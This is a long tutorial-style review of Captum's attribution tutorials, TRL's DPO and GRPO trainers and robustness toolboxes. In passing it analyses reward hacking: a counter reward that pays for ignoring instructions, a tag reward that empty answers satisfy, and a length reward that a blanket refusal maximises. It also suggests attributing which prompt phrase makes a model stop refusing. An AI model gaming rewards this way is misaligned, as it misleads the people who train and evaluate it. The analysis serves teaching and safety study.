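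| The input plus random noise | The user can set the amount of noise | Some pixels match by chance |

Averaging over many random baselines reduces the chance matches, but the student still has to decide where the baselines come from. Captum's Gradient SHAP accepts a set of them. The PyPI example passes ten but draws them from noise around zero with a standard deviation of 0.001, so they are nearly identical. A student who copies the call should replace them with real rows from the training data. Researchers haven't settled on a general way to choose baselines either. *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* proposes another, on the grounds that ambiguity in the choice may seriously damage the credibility of the explanations.

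### What zero means on the Titanic

The "Getting started" notebook on Titanic survival doesn't specify a baseline. It states that the default is zero and calls this reasonable for the task, which is more than most of the documentation offers, but it doesn't explain why.

A baseline of zero for age and fare represents a newborn with a free ticket. The attribution for a 30-year-old's age is therefore 30 times the average gradient along the path from that baseline to the passenger's actual values. Because this compares the passenger with a newborn, it doesn't explain why the model rates the passenger differently from other adults.

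The baseline is stranger for the categorical features. *Small changes to the getting started tutorial* (2025), by the GitHub user j-t-1, corrected the spelling in the passage on preparing the data, where sex, port of embarkation and passenger class each become a set of columns holding ones and zeros. A woman has a 1 under "female" and a 0 under "male". The baseline has a 0 in all of these columns, so it represents a passenger with no sex, port of embarkation or class. The "male" column therefore gets an attribution of exactly zero for every woman, as does the "female" column for every man, whatever the network has learned.

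A baseline that describes a possible passenger would be easier to interpret. A student could use a 30-year-old man in third class who boarded at Southampton, and the attributions would then divide up the difference between the model's output for him and its output for the passenger being explained. Averaging the attributions over a hundred real passengers used as baselines would avoid relying on a single baseline.

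### What zero means for a pixel

The CIFAR tutorial explains a small network that sorts photographs into ten classes. Its code sets `baselines=input * 0`, which gives a medium grey image, though a reader would probably assume it was black. Zero is grey because the notebook has already subtracted 0.5 from every pixel and divided by 0.5, which makes black −1 and white 1. The method is insensitive to the baseline's colour, so patches of grey sea or overcast sky would get little credit even if the network relied on them. A student who wants a black baseline has to pass an image filled with −1.

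The same expression means a different colour in other notebooks. Many networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, take images with the collection's average colour subtracted from each pixel. For those networks, zero is that average, a brownish grey, and black is about −2.

The tutorial's example could also mislead students. It uses a photograph of a plane that the network classifies as a ship, with a probability of 0.67. The code passes the true label as the target, so every attribution explains the score for "plane". But the notebook prints "Predicted: ship" just before the charts, so a student could easily think the coloured pixels show why the network chose "ship". Passing the predicted class as the target would show that, and students would learn more from comparing the two maps than from seeing either alone.

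The notebook prints a convergence delta of 0.0243 but not the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline, so a reader can't tell whether 0.0243 is small.

### One interface for different questions

In Captum, a student creates an object for a method and calls `attribute` on it. Kokhlikyan and colleagues designed the library this way so that users could easily compare methods and switch between them. This helps with teaching because a class can try four methods in one session instead of learning four programs. The CIFAR notebook defines one short helper function and reuses it for three of its four maps.

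Methods that share a call don't necessarily answer the same question. For f = 2x₁ + x₂ at (0,3), three calls give three different rankings or sizes:

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 2 | 1 | How fast does the output change near this input? |
| Integrated gradients from (0,0) | 0 | 3 | What accounts for the difference from (0,0)? |
| Integrated gradients from (5,3) | −10 | 0 | What accounts for the difference from (5,3)? |

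Setting `multiply_by_inputs=False` changes what integrated gradients measures. Captum then leaves out the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ), and the method returns 2 and 1 from either baseline, the same as saliency. On the reference page, this version is called "local" attribution and the usual one "global", terms a beginner would have to look up.

The four maps in the CIFAR notebook show different quantities, although they look like alternatives. The saliency map shows the size of each gradient without its sign. The integrated gradients and DeepLIFT maps keep the sign, so they can show evidence against the class. The fourth map averages squared attributions over 100 noisy copies of the image, so none of its values are negative. A student who picks the clearest map may just be choosing the one with the least visual noise.

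Agreement between methods can also mislead. In the toy example on Captum's PyPI page, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT give the same scores to four decimal places. Both use a zero baseline, so their agreement isn't evidence that zero was a good choice. A student should change the baseline while keeping the method fixed, and then do the reverse.

Some teachers already add what the shared interface leaves out. In a 2023 notebook for the Stanford course CS224U, Christopher Potts uses a one-line model, f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), whose output is 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 2. Multiplying the input by its gradient gives zero in both cases. At x = 2, integrated gradients gives 2 × ½ = 1, because the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the rest. Students learn why integrated gradients replaced the simpler method, but Potts also uses a zero baseline and doesn't compare it with others on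 this model.

### Whether a map depends on the trained model

An attribution map can look convincing and still contain little information about what the model learned. Kokhlikyan and colleagues acknowledge that visual explanations can mislead, citing *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) by Adebayo and others, who replaced a network's trained weights with random ones and recomputed the maps. A map that hardly changes can't be evidence of anything the network learned in training. Maps from plain gradients changed, but those from guided backpropagation, which Captum also includes, stayed much the same.

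The linear example shows how a baseline can cause this. With any numbers w₁ and w₂ in place of the coefficients 2 and 1, the attributions at (0,3) from the baseline (0,0) are 0 and 3w₂, so x₂ gets all the credit. From the baseline (5,3), they are −5w₁ and 0, so x₁ gets it all. The sizes change with the weights, but a chart that rescales its colours would mostly hide that. In an image, the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) can similarly make the picture's outline appear in the attribution map.

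Captum's developers returned to the subject in a 2021 workshop paper, *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, which is on Captum's list of talks and papers. They found that conclusions about images did not apply directly to text. They also traced part of the similarity between image maps to multiplication by the input, which carries the picture's structure into the map regardless of the model's weights.

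A map that stays the same isn't always wrong. If the image is a white digit on a black background, almost any network has to use the digit's pixels, so a good map might change little. Passing the test is also weak evidence that a method works, since a method that produced pure noise would give a different map every time. The test is most useful for ruling methods out, and it works best on images where several regions could plausibly matter.

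Students could run this test in the CIFAR notebook with a few extra lines. The notebook defines the network before it loads the trained weights, so a second call to `Net()` creates an untrained copy. Running the same attribution on both networks and comparing the maps would take minutes. The notebook doesn't suggest this comparison, and the PyPI page lists the paper by Adebayo's group only as the reference for `NoiseTunnel`, a tool that smooths attributions.

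### The metrics the tutorials leave out

Captum includes two measures for checking attributions. Infidelity measures how badly the attributions predict the change in the model's output when the input is perturbed. Maximum sensitivity measures how much the attributions change when the input changes slightly. Lower values are better for both.

Captum's tutorials teach little, if anything, about the library's two measures of explanation quality. None of the nineteen tutorial descriptions on Captum's index mentions either measure. The metrics in the robustness tutorial measure attacks on the model rather than the quality of an explanation. The CIFAR notebook and both language-model notebooks use neither measure, and the PyPI page has no example of them. A student could finish these lessons without learning how to test the attribution maps they produce.

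The metrics wouldn't remove the need for judgement. In one example, Kokhlikyan and colleagues explain a film review classifier and add random noise of a set size to its inputs. Someone has to choose the size and kind of noise, much as someone has to choose a baseline. A method can also have low sensitivity and still be useless, because one that gave every input the same attributions would score perfectly. In the linear example, a small change to the input changes the attributions by the same amount with either baseline, so stability gives no reason to prefer one.

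A teacher who wants to add evaluation can use Quantus, a separate library for evaluating explanations. Its notebook *Tutorial Getting Started with Tabular Data* takes its model from Captum's Titanic tutorial, so students who have finished that tutorial could go straight on to the Quantus notebook with a network they already know.

### The language-model tutorials

Captum's best lesson on baselines is in its Llama 2 tutorial, which shows how to find the parts of a prompt that make a particular ending more likely. The prompt is the unfinished text "Dave lives in Palm Coast, FL and is a lawyer. His personal interests include". The tutorial starts with feature ablation, using the ending's probability as the output.

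The maintainers first treat every token, a word or piece of a word, as a feature, but this splits "Palm" into two pieces that mean nothing separately. They then define five features, for the name, city, state, occupation and pronoun. By default, Captum deletes a feature without replacing it. The maintainers explain that this is a poor choice here because removing "Dave" leaves the sentence without a subject, so the model reacts to broken English as well as to the missing name.

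The notebook's next baseline is a different person, a doctor called Sarah in Seattle. Compared with Seattle, Palm Coast makes "playing golf" more likely and "hiking" less likely. The notebook explicitly presents this as a comparison with one baseline, which the image tutorials never do. It then uses several alternatives for each feature, and groups the name with the pronoun and the city with the state so that each pair changes together. Four names, two cities and five occupations make 40 possible baselines. The code averages over only three draws, so a careful student would increase the number and check whether the scores stabilize.

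The maintainers also explain when ablation fails. Suppose the model predicts golf for anyone who is a lawyer or lives in Palm Coast. If a person fits both descriptions, removing either fact alone doesn't change the prediction, so ablation gives both facts a score of zero. Shapley values also consider removing both, and give each fact half the credit. The notebook switches to Shapley values for that reason. Few Captum lessons introduce a method by showing the weakness of the previous one.

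The last part, which uses a version of integrated gradients, doesn't take this care. The code sets no baseline, and the maintainers report without comment that the most important token is "lives". In the earlier analysis, "lives" was part of the fixed text and couldn't receive a score, so the two results aren't comparable. According to Captum's reference page for text inputs, the default baseline is token number 0, which is commonly the "unknown" token. But the meaning of token 0 can depend on the model. A commenter on GitHub points out that for BERT, an older language model, it is effectively the padding token, which fills up short texts.

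The notebook's text also contains two errors that a student could copy into a report. It names the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, but the code loads the 13-billion-parameter version. It also describes the first ending it explains, about playing the guitar, as the model's earlier output, but the model had written "travel, golf, and hiking".

The newer language-model tutorial uses Google's Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters. The model describes a photograph as a light teal Volkswagen Beetle against a yellow wall with two brown doors. The tutorial covers up one part of the image at a time and measures the effect on each word of the description. It compares a plain grid of 20 cells with 14 regions that follow the outlines of objects, and shows that the scores depend on how the image is divided.

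The newer tutorial teaches less about baselines than the older notebook. The maintainers mention that a "baseline color" replaces each covered region, but they never set the colour or discuss it. The choice could matter a great deal here, because four of the words to explain are "teal", "yellow", "brown" and "light". Covering the wall with a shade close to yellow would probably make it look less important for the word "yellow" than covering it with blue. Repeating the run with two colours would be a good exercise for anyone with the hardware. The model takes up about 62 gigabytes, because the code loads it at two bytes per parameter, although the text describes it as compressed.

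The first notebook adds more than the second because it shows students how to improve a comparison step by step. Neither includes a safety example, such as finding which part of a prompt makes a model stop refusing. The Llama 2 method would suit that well, because a student could replace one phrase of the request at a time with a harmless alternative.

### The PyTorch lesson that stopped working

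PyTorch's *Model Understanding with Captum* (2021), a beginner lesson on PyTorch's site, originally taught three attribution methods and then Captum Insights, a tool for exploring the results in a browser. Captum's maintainers announced the withdrawal of Insights in the 0.8.0 release notes, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of captum*, and removed it in version 0.9.0, in February 2026. The lesson told readers to install the latest Captum, and its installation command specified a version of the plotting library Matplotlib but not of Captum, so the final section began to fail at the line that imports `captum.insights`. PyTorch's maintainers had last verified the page in November 2024. They repaired it in May 2026, after someone reported the fault that month.

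Contributors proposed two repairs. *Update Captum tutorial dependencies for Captum 0.8.0* would have kept the whole lesson by pinning Captum to the last version that included Insights, but students would have learned an unsupported tool. The maintainers instead merged a change that removed Insights, deleting 120 lines and adding seven. This keeps the lesson compatible with current software, and the three remaining methods are more useful than Insights.

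The deleted section also contained the lesson's only remark about baselines, a code comment that the all-zeros baseline "may differ depending on your data". The earlier call to integrated gradients passes no baseline, so a student who reads the repaired version may not learn that the method uses one.

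## What TRL's pages teach about preference and reward training

TRL's trainers can compare the model in training with a reference model, usually a copy from before training began, much as integrated gradients compares an input with a baseline. The KL penalty discourages the model from moving away from the reference model, and beta sets the strength of the penalty. In TRL, beta defaults to 0.1 for DPO and 0 for GRPO, so a student who copies the GRPO example trains a model with no KL penalty.

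### From comparisons to a reward model

Most people find it easier to choose the better of two answers than to give either one a score. A reward model learns scores from those choices. For a prompt x, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, training reduces the loss

L = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

where r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the gap between two scores into the probability that people prefer y⁺. Equal scores give a probability of 0.50 and a loss of 0.69. A gap of 1 gives a probability of 0.73 and a loss of 0.31.

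The loss depends only on the gap between the preferred answer's score, r⁺, and the rejected answer's score, r⁻, so scores of 102 and 101 fit the data as well as 2 and 1. Hugging Face describes two optional changes in TRL's paper index. One adds η(r⁺ + r⁻)² to the loss, which centres the two scores around zero. The other, from the Llama 2 paper, subtracts a margin from the gap. The margin is 1 if the annotator called the preferred answer "significantly better" and 1/3 if "slightly better", so the model is trained to separate clear cases more widely than close ones.

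People often disagree about which answer is better. If 60% prefer answer A and 40% prefer B, the loss is lowest when A's score is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405, above B's. The views of the 40% are reflected only in how small that gap is. Whether those views affect the finished language model depends on beta.

### What beta does

With a KL penalty, training maximises the average reward minus beta times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. The best possible model has a simple form:

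π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π_ref is the reference model's probability for an answer, and Z(x) is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to one. The formula multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor that grows with its reward. When the reward is positive, a smaller beta makes this factor larger.

Suppose the reference model gives two answers probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, and their rewards are 0 and 1. At a beta of 1, the rare answer's weight becomes 0.01 × e, or 0.027, while the common answer's stays at 0.99, so the rare answer's share of the total is 2.7%. At a beta of 0.1, its weight is 0.01 × e¹⁰, or 220, and its share is 99.6%. As beta falls to 0, its share approaches 100%.

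If the rare answer is a correct proof that the model seldom finds, the student wants a small beta. But the arithmetic would be the same if it were a false but flattering answer that a reward model had scored too highly. The penalty only limits how far a reward can move the model, whether or not the rewarded answer is good.

The 60/40 case works the same way. If the reference model was equally likely to give A or B, a beta of 1 leads to A 60% of the time, matching the share of people who preferred it. A beta of 0.1 leads to A 98% of the time, and a beta of 0 removes B. The choice of beta, though it looks purely technical, therefore also determines how much the trained model reflects a minority's preferences.

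### DPO step by step

DPO uses the same formula but skips the reward model. Solving the formula for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

Two answers to the same prompt share the same Z(x), so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the difference into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss, in which π is the model in training:

L = −log σ( β [ log π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x) ] )

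Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* gives this loss without the derivation. A student who reads only that page could easily think DPO is an alternative to KL-penalised training, when it is a more direct way to reach the same solution.

The maintainers also describe beta in two ways that seem to conflict but are both true, at different stages of training. Beside the formula, they say beta "controls the strength of the preference signal". In the list of settings, they say a higher beta means less deviation from the reference model. At the start of training, the push on the model is proportional to beta, but a higher beta also makes that push fade sooner. For the 60/40 pair, the loss stops falling once the odds of A over B have grown by a factor of 1.5^(1/β), which is 1.5 at a beta of 1 and 58 at the default of 0.1.

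That stopping point exists only if the data includes the disagreement. Each row of a preference dataset has one chosen and one rejected answer. If a pair appears only once, the data looks unanimous, and the loss keeps falling as the two probabilities move further apart, without limit. The paper index covers this problem under IPO, a variant students can select with `loss_type="ipo"`. According to Hugging Face's summary, near-unanimous preferences effectively weaken the KL penalty in DPO, which explains why DPO overfits.

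TRL's maintainers warn on the DPO page that, in practice, DPO usually widens the gap between preferred and rejected answers by making the rejected ones less likely, rather than by making the preferred ones more likely. Suppose the log-ratio falls to −5 for the preferred answer and to −25 for the rejected one. At a beta of 0.1, the margin is 2 and the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.13, which looks like success even though the preferred answer is now about 150 times less likely than before training. TRL logs `rewards/chosen`, which reveals this drop, so a student should watch it as well as `rewards/margins`.

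### GRPO step by step

Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* divides the method into four steps.

1. The model writes a group of G answers to each prompt. The default is eight.
2. A reward function or reward model scores them. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
3. The trainer estimates the KL divergence from the reference model.
4. The trainer updates the model to reduce the loss.

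The loss is

L = −(1 / Σ|oᵢ|) Σᵢ Σₜ [ (π / [π]no grad) Aᵢ − β D_KL ]

where |oᵢ| is the number of tokens in answer i, Aᵢ is its advantage, and the sums run over every token of every answer. The fraction looks odd because its top and bottom are equal. "No grad" tells the software to treat the bottom as a constant, so the update raises or lowers each token's log-probability in proportion to the advantage. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. If a model reaches the right result through a mistaken step, training reinforces the mistake too.

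The trainer computes the KL term at each token as ρ − log ρ − 1, where ρ is the reference model's probability for that token divided by the current model's. The term is zero when the two probabilities are equal. If the current model gives a token 0.50 and the reference model gives it 0.25, the term is about 0.19.

Students may confuse the KL penalty with clipping, which GRPO inherited from PPO. Clipping compares the model with the version that generated the current batch of answers and ignores changes beyond about 20%. It limits how far the model moves in one round of training, while the KL penalty limits its total distance from the starting model. By default, TRL makes only one update per batch, and the maintainers note that clipping then drops out of the objective. If beta is also 0, only the small learning rate, a cap on gradient size and the length of the run limit how far the model moves.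 The same page still introduces GRPO as a method that keeps the model close to the reference.

The loss printed during GRPO training can mislead, and the average reward is a better number to watch. In *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, a user worried that a model wasn't learning. Someone replied by multiplying the final KL divergence, 0.00055, by the default beta of the time, 0.04, which gave almost exactly the reported loss of 0.00002. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so if each answer counts equally, they cancel in the printed total and leave only the KL penalty. The model can still learn because the updates act on different tokens and don't cancel. With beta at 0, the printed loss has even less to do with progress. Hugging Face's *Quickstart* suggests a different learning rate under "Loss not decreasing?" That advice makes sense for the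 supervised fine-tuning in its sample code, but GRPO beginners get no warning there that it doesn't apply to them.

### What the quick-start examples leave out

*Quickstart* has a short program for each of four trainers. The GRPO one trains a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters on DeepMath-103K, a collection of mathematics problems:

`trainer = GRPOTrainer(model="Qwen/Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct", train_dataset=dataset, reward_funcs=accuracy_reward)`

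The code is easy to read, but running it takes substantial compute. On the longer GRPO page, the maintainers estimate that a run takes about a day on eight GPUs.

The example is a sensible introduction to the algorithm because mathematics problems have answers that a program can check, so a student can see the reward rise and know roughly what it means. But using mathematics also leaves out the questions that make reward training a safety subject. Nobody has to decide whose judgement the reward represents, and the page does not suggest looking for ways to earn the reward without solving the problem.

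The example on TRL's DPO page uses UltraFeedback, a dataset whose preferences come from scores that GPT-4 gave to other models' answers. The page quotes an abstract about aligning models with human preferences but doesn't describe the dataset's origin, so a student could reasonably assume that people chose the preferred answers.

GRPO accepts several reward functions and adds their scores, each with a weight of 1 unless the user sets `reward_weights`. A student who combines a helpfulness reward with a harmlessness reward and leaves the weights equal is making a value judgement without consciously choosing it, because a helpful but harmful answer can then score the same as a harmless but useless one.

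The GRPO page also contains good examples of flawed rewards, although the maintainers don't present them that way. In one, a model can use a tool to add to a counter. The prompts ask it to increase the counter by a number from one to six, and the reward is the counter's final value. A model asked to add 3 therefore gets a higher reward for adding 1,000 than for adding 3. The maintainers call this a dummy reward in a comment, but they don't mention that it encourages the model to ignore the instruction.

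Another function rewards answers that put the reasoning and then the result inside tags. Its search pattern accepts empty tags, so an answer with no content gets the full reward. The pattern also fails on line breaks, so careful reasoning that spans two lines gets nothing. In a third example, which mixes math and programming tasks, the dataset labels the programming tasks "code", but the reward function looks for "coding". If a student added the missing checking functions and ran the example, no programming answer would receive a reward. The mismatch was already there when version 0.16.1 was current and remained at version 1.6.0.

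A teacher could build a better lesson from these three mistakes than from the quick start. A reader can find each one in a few minutes, and a small model is enough to demonstrate the counter.

### Does evidence from mathematics justify a beta of zero?

GRPO's default beta of 0 leaves out the KL term. The maintainers explain that several recent studies found the term "not essential for training with GRPO", and that leaving it out has become common practice. They cite *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* and *DAPO*, all 2025 papers about training models to reason. The default also saves memory and time because the trainer doesn't load the reference model.

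Two of those papers give reasons that TRL's page omits. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* explains that the penalty keeps a model near the kind of answers that a learned reward scores accurately. A rule that checks the final answer doesn't become less accurate as the model changes, so the penalty loses its purpose. *DAPO* argues that RLHF aims to adjust behaviour without moving far from the starting model, whereas long reasoning requires the model to move a long way. Both arguments support a beta of 0 for mathematics but not for a learned reward, and the first is nearly an argument against it in that case.

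A student can replace `accuracy_reward` with a reward model by changing only the `reward_funcs` argument, which accepts the model's name. `beta` stays at 0 unless the student also sets it.

A small example shows the danger. Suppose the reference model gives a good answer half the time, a poor one almost as often, and a confident falsehood once in a thousand attempts. A reward model scores them 0.8, 0.2 and 1.0, so it is right about the first two and wrong about the third. The formula for the best possible model gives these shares:

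| Beta | Good answer | Poor answer | Falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.0% | 49.9% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 64.5% | 35.3% | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 98.3% | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| 0.04 | 77.1% | under 0.1% | 22.9% |
| Close to 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Lowering beta helps at first and then does harm, while the average reward keeps rising. These results describe where perfect training would end. A real run may stop long before that point or never generate the falsehood.

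Two TRL recipes for learned rewards keep a KL penalty. The RLOO recipe, which reproduces a 2024 paper on learning from human feedback, sets its coefficient, beta, to 0.03, and the PPO recipe uses 0.05. These values can't be compared directly with each other or with DPO's 0.1, because the methods apply the penalty differently. The paper index also includes RPO, a 2024 method that adds a supervised loss to DPO to stop the model from choosing answers with misleadingly high rewards. Some groups kept the KL penalty even in reasoning training. INTELLECT-2 used 0.001, and the DeepSeek-V3.2 report of December 2025 describes a better way to estimate the KL divergence instead of dropping it.

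SimPO and ORPO, two methods from 2024, learn from preference pairs without a reference model. According to Hugging Face's summaries, SimPO is simpler and more effective than existing preference methods, and a model trained with ORPO did better than larger ones on key evaluations. So preference training can work without a reference model. But these methods learn from a fixed set of answers, whereas GRPO keeps generating new ones and reinforcing whichever score highest, so it is much more likely to find an answer that the reward model overrates.

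Checkable rewards can have this problem too. One reward function on the GRPO page extracts the final answer with a pattern that stops at the first closing brace. If the model writes one half as a LaTeX fraction, the function captures only part of it and marks a correct answer wrong, so a model trained on that reward would learn to avoid fractions.

The evidence supports a beta of 0 for rewards that a sound program can check. For a learned reward, a student should set beta explicitly, try at least two values and judge the answers with something other than the reward model. TRL logs the KL divergence only when beta is above zero, so the default omits this useful information. A tiny value such as 0.000001 would leave training almost unchanged and record how far the model moves, but it would require the extra memory.

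### How scaling changes the advantages

GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group of 16 answers, suppose a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. If one answer is correct, the average reward is 0.0625, and the correct answer's advantage before scaling is 0.94. If eight are correct, each correct answer's advantage before scaling is 0.50.

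| Scaling | Correct answer when 1 of 16 is correct | Correct answer when 8 of 16 are correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| By group, dividing by n | 3.87 | 1.00 |
| By group, dividing by n − 1 | 3.75 | 0.97 |
| By batch, dividing by n | 2.09 | 1.11 |

The two middle rows differ because there are two common definitions of the standard deviation, and the formula on the GRPO page doesn't specify which one it uses. TRL runs on PyTorch, whose standard deviation function divides by n − 1 by default, so a student would probably see 3.75 and 0.97. The last row treats the two groups as one whole batch.

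Without scaling, a success on the hard question counts 1.9 times as much as a success on the medium one. Group scaling raises this to 3.9 times. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* calls the effect a question-level difficulty bias. It also applies to very easy questions. If 15 of 16 answers are correct, the one failure gets an advantage of −3.87. A rare success may deserve extra weight because the model has more to learn from it. But it may also be a lucky guess or a marking error, and scaling gives those the same extra weight.

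Scaling can also magnify tiny differences in a learned reward, which the mathematics example doesn't show. Suppose a reward model gives eight answers 0.70 and the other eight 0.71. The advantages are about −1 and 1, just as if half the answers had been right and half wrong, even though the 0.01 difference may be pure noise. If all the rewards are identical, the advantages are zero, and TRL reports how often this happens as `frac_reward_zero_std`.

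A student can turn scaling off with `scale_rewards=False`, though the maintainers note that update size then depends on the raw scale of the reward. Setting `scale_rewards="batch"` still subtracts the group's average but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. This preserves the 1.9 ratio, and *Tricks or Traps?*, a 2025 paper cited by Hugging Face, found batch scaling more robust. Scaling also changes the effect of a given beta. Dividing rewards by 0.24, as in the hard group, makes them about four times larger relative to the KL penalty.

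### Length bias and the choice of loss

The original GRPO loss divides each answer's contribution by the answer's length. This stops long answers from dominating, but it also makes each token in a long answer count for less. Correct answers therefore get a stronger push per token when they are short. A long wrong answer gets a weaker penalty per token than a short wrong one, so training favors longer wrong answers.

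Suppose a batch contains one answer of 50 tokens and another of 200. The table shows how much each token's advantage counts under three of TRL's loss options, with the default limit of 256 tokens.

| `loss_type` | Divides by | Token in the 50-token answer | Token in the 200-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| `grpo` | Each answer's length | 0.0100 | 0.0025 |
| `dapo` (default) | All tokens in the batch | 0.0040 | 0.0040 |
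| `dr_grpo` | A constant | 0.0020 | 0.0020 |

The default gives tokens in both answers the same weight, but that weight still depends on the answers' lengths. If the second answer had also been 50 tokens long, every token would have counted for 0.0100 instead of 0.0040. Only dividing by the constant avoids this. The GRPO page is inconsistent about the remaining bias. In the explanation of the losses, the maintainers write that the DAPO version reduces the bias without eliminating it. In the list of settings, they write that the DAPO paper introduced this version to eliminate the bias, and they don't mention that some remains.

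Another default can affect length more directly. TRL cuts off answers at 256 tokens, while the DeepSeek-R1 recipe allows 32,768. A model that needs 400 tokens to solve a problem is cut off before it gives its result and probably gets no reward, so training favours short solutions for reasons unrelated to their quality. Setting `mask_truncated_completions=True` leaves unfinished answers out of the loss. It is off by default, although the maintainers cite DAPO, which recommends it as good practice. A student who runs the mathematics example should check `completions/clipped_ratio`, the share of answers cut short, before drawing conclusions about what the model can learn.

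Standard DPO is also sensitive to length and often makes models wordy, according to work described in TRL's paper index. TRL provides two remedies, `ld_alpha` and the `sigmoid_norm` loss, but neither is on by default, so a student has to know to enable them.

### How the defaults changed

TRL's maintainers deserve credit for stating on the GRPO page where their version departs from the original paper. Beside the formulas, they explain that they no longer divide by each answer's length and that they set beta to 0. They name the papers that persuaded them and the settings that reverse each choice. They kept group scaling but warn that it may cause difficulty bias. SHAP's introductory notebook and Captum's image tutorial are less open about their main choices. A student who wants something closer to the published method can write `GRPOConfig(beta=0.04, loss_type="grpo")`.

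The maintainers don't explain how the defaults changed over time, so a reader has to compare old editions of Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* page, such as one from around version 0.16.1 and the one for version 0.22.1.

| | Around 0.16.1 | 0.22.1 | Around 1.6.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| Default loss | `bnpo` | `dapo` | `dapo` |
| Loss options | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| Sampling temperature | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
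| Quick start rewards | Answers near 20 characters | Many different letters | Correct mathematics |

The learning rate, the group size of eight and the limit of 256 tokens stayed the same throughout. A script from the first period that left out beta would have included a KL penalty then, but now runs without one.

In the earliest edition, the maintainers warned that a beta of 0 could be numerically unstable in long runs. By version 0.22.1, they had removed the warning and made 0 the default. The newer page cites evidence that models train well without the penalty, but it doesn't mention the earlier concern about instability.

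The old default loss, `bnpo`, divided by the number of tokens in the local batch, so with a batch size of one it became the original, length-biased GRPO loss. Reducing the batch size to one is the standard fix for running out of memory, and *Quickstart* still recommends it, so students with the weakest hardware were the most likely to get the biased loss. The current default counts tokens across the whole accumulated batch, which avoids the problem.

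The quick start's new accuracy reward teaches a more realistic use of GRPO than the old reward for answers near 20 characters, but it makes the gap between the reward and a good answer much harder to see. The old reward has no practical use, but it is such an obviously poor goal that a student can hardly miss the gap. The prompts were Reddit posts to summarise, and "I can't answer that." has exactly 20 characters, so a model could earn the maximum reward by refusing every time.

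DPO's beta seems to have stayed at 0.1, the value in the original paper, but the advice around it has changed. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* for version 0.9.4 told readers to start with supervised fine-tuning, so that the preference data would resemble what the model already writes. The current page drops this step. Its example still works because the Qwen3 model it loads has already had this training, but a student who substitutes a base model would skip the step without knowing it existed.

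TRL's pages give different defaults for `use_bias_correction_kl`, which corrects a bias in the KL estimate. The GRPO page from around version 1.6.0 lists it as off, while the paper index from around 1.10.0 describes it as on. Either the default changed or one page is wrong, so a student who sets beta above zero should print the value in the installed version.

### The paper index and the smol course as teaching texts

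The paper index is the closest thing TRL has to a reading list. Each entry links to a paper, summarizes it in a few sentences, and gives the code for its settings. A student can go from an idea to the code argument that controls it in under a minute. The index also shows where TRL's support is incomplete. For example, it lists five components of DAPO and marks one as unsupported.

However, *DeepSeekMath*, the original GRPO paper, does state its main hyperparameters, contrary to the index. It reports a KL coefficient of 0.04, a learning rate of 0.000001 and 64 answers per question. TRL's earlier beta of 0.04 therefore matched the paper's. A student who relied on the DeepSeek-R1 settings that the index lists instead would think the original method's KL penalty was forty times weaker than it was.

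The summaries mostly repeat each paper's own claims. According to them, KTO matches or surpasses DPO-style methods, SPPO achieves state-of-the-art performance, and the two changes in *Tricks or Traps?* surpass both GRPO and DAPO. These results come from different models and tests, so they can't be placed in a single ranking, and the index has no entry that compares them or reports a failed replication. The index is ordered by the library's trainers rather than by how the ideas developed. Someone who already knows the field can use it well, but a beginner gets dozens of recommendations with no way to choose between them.

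The index also tends to reduce a paper to the part that TRL implements. *Helping or Herding?* is about reward hacking, in which a model exploits errors in its reward. According to its subtitle, combining several reward models reduces the problem without eliminating it, but the entry covers only the term that centres scores around zero. The DeepSeek-R1 summary describes four stages of training, the last of which uses human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, but the code that follows is for the reasoning stages. One summary does describe reward hacking. Models began repeating themselves when a reward depended on length, so the researchers added a penalty for repetition. This would make a good case study, but students will find it only if they are reading about length-scaled rewards.

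Hugging Face recommends the smol course as a structured introduction. The DPO page links to the course's second chapter, but the GRPO page doesn't link to the course at all. The course originally taught instruction tuning first and preference alignment second, an order the DPO page no longer explains. Its exercises used small models that run on modest hardware, and it had a chapter on evaluation, a topic missing from TRL's contents page. A teacher should assign the course before the trainer pages and the paper index after them, then have each student read one of the indexed papers in full and compare it with its entry.

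## What robustness toolboxes teach about testing a model

Robustness toolboxes cover the evaluation step that TRL's contents page leaves out. A student supplies a trained image classifier and some test images, picks an attack, and gets back altered images that the classifier may misclassify. Computing the classifier's accuracy on those images takes one more line of code. That accuracy depends on how thoroughly the attack searches for errors, which depends on settings the student has probably left at their defaults.

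### What the attacker can do

A robustness figure needs a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can change. The attacker may want any wrong answer or one particular wrong answer. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full access to the network, from black-box attacks, made without that access. It describes white-box attacks as easier but less realistic. Testers often use white-box attacks because a model that resists an attacker who knows everything should also resist one who knows less.

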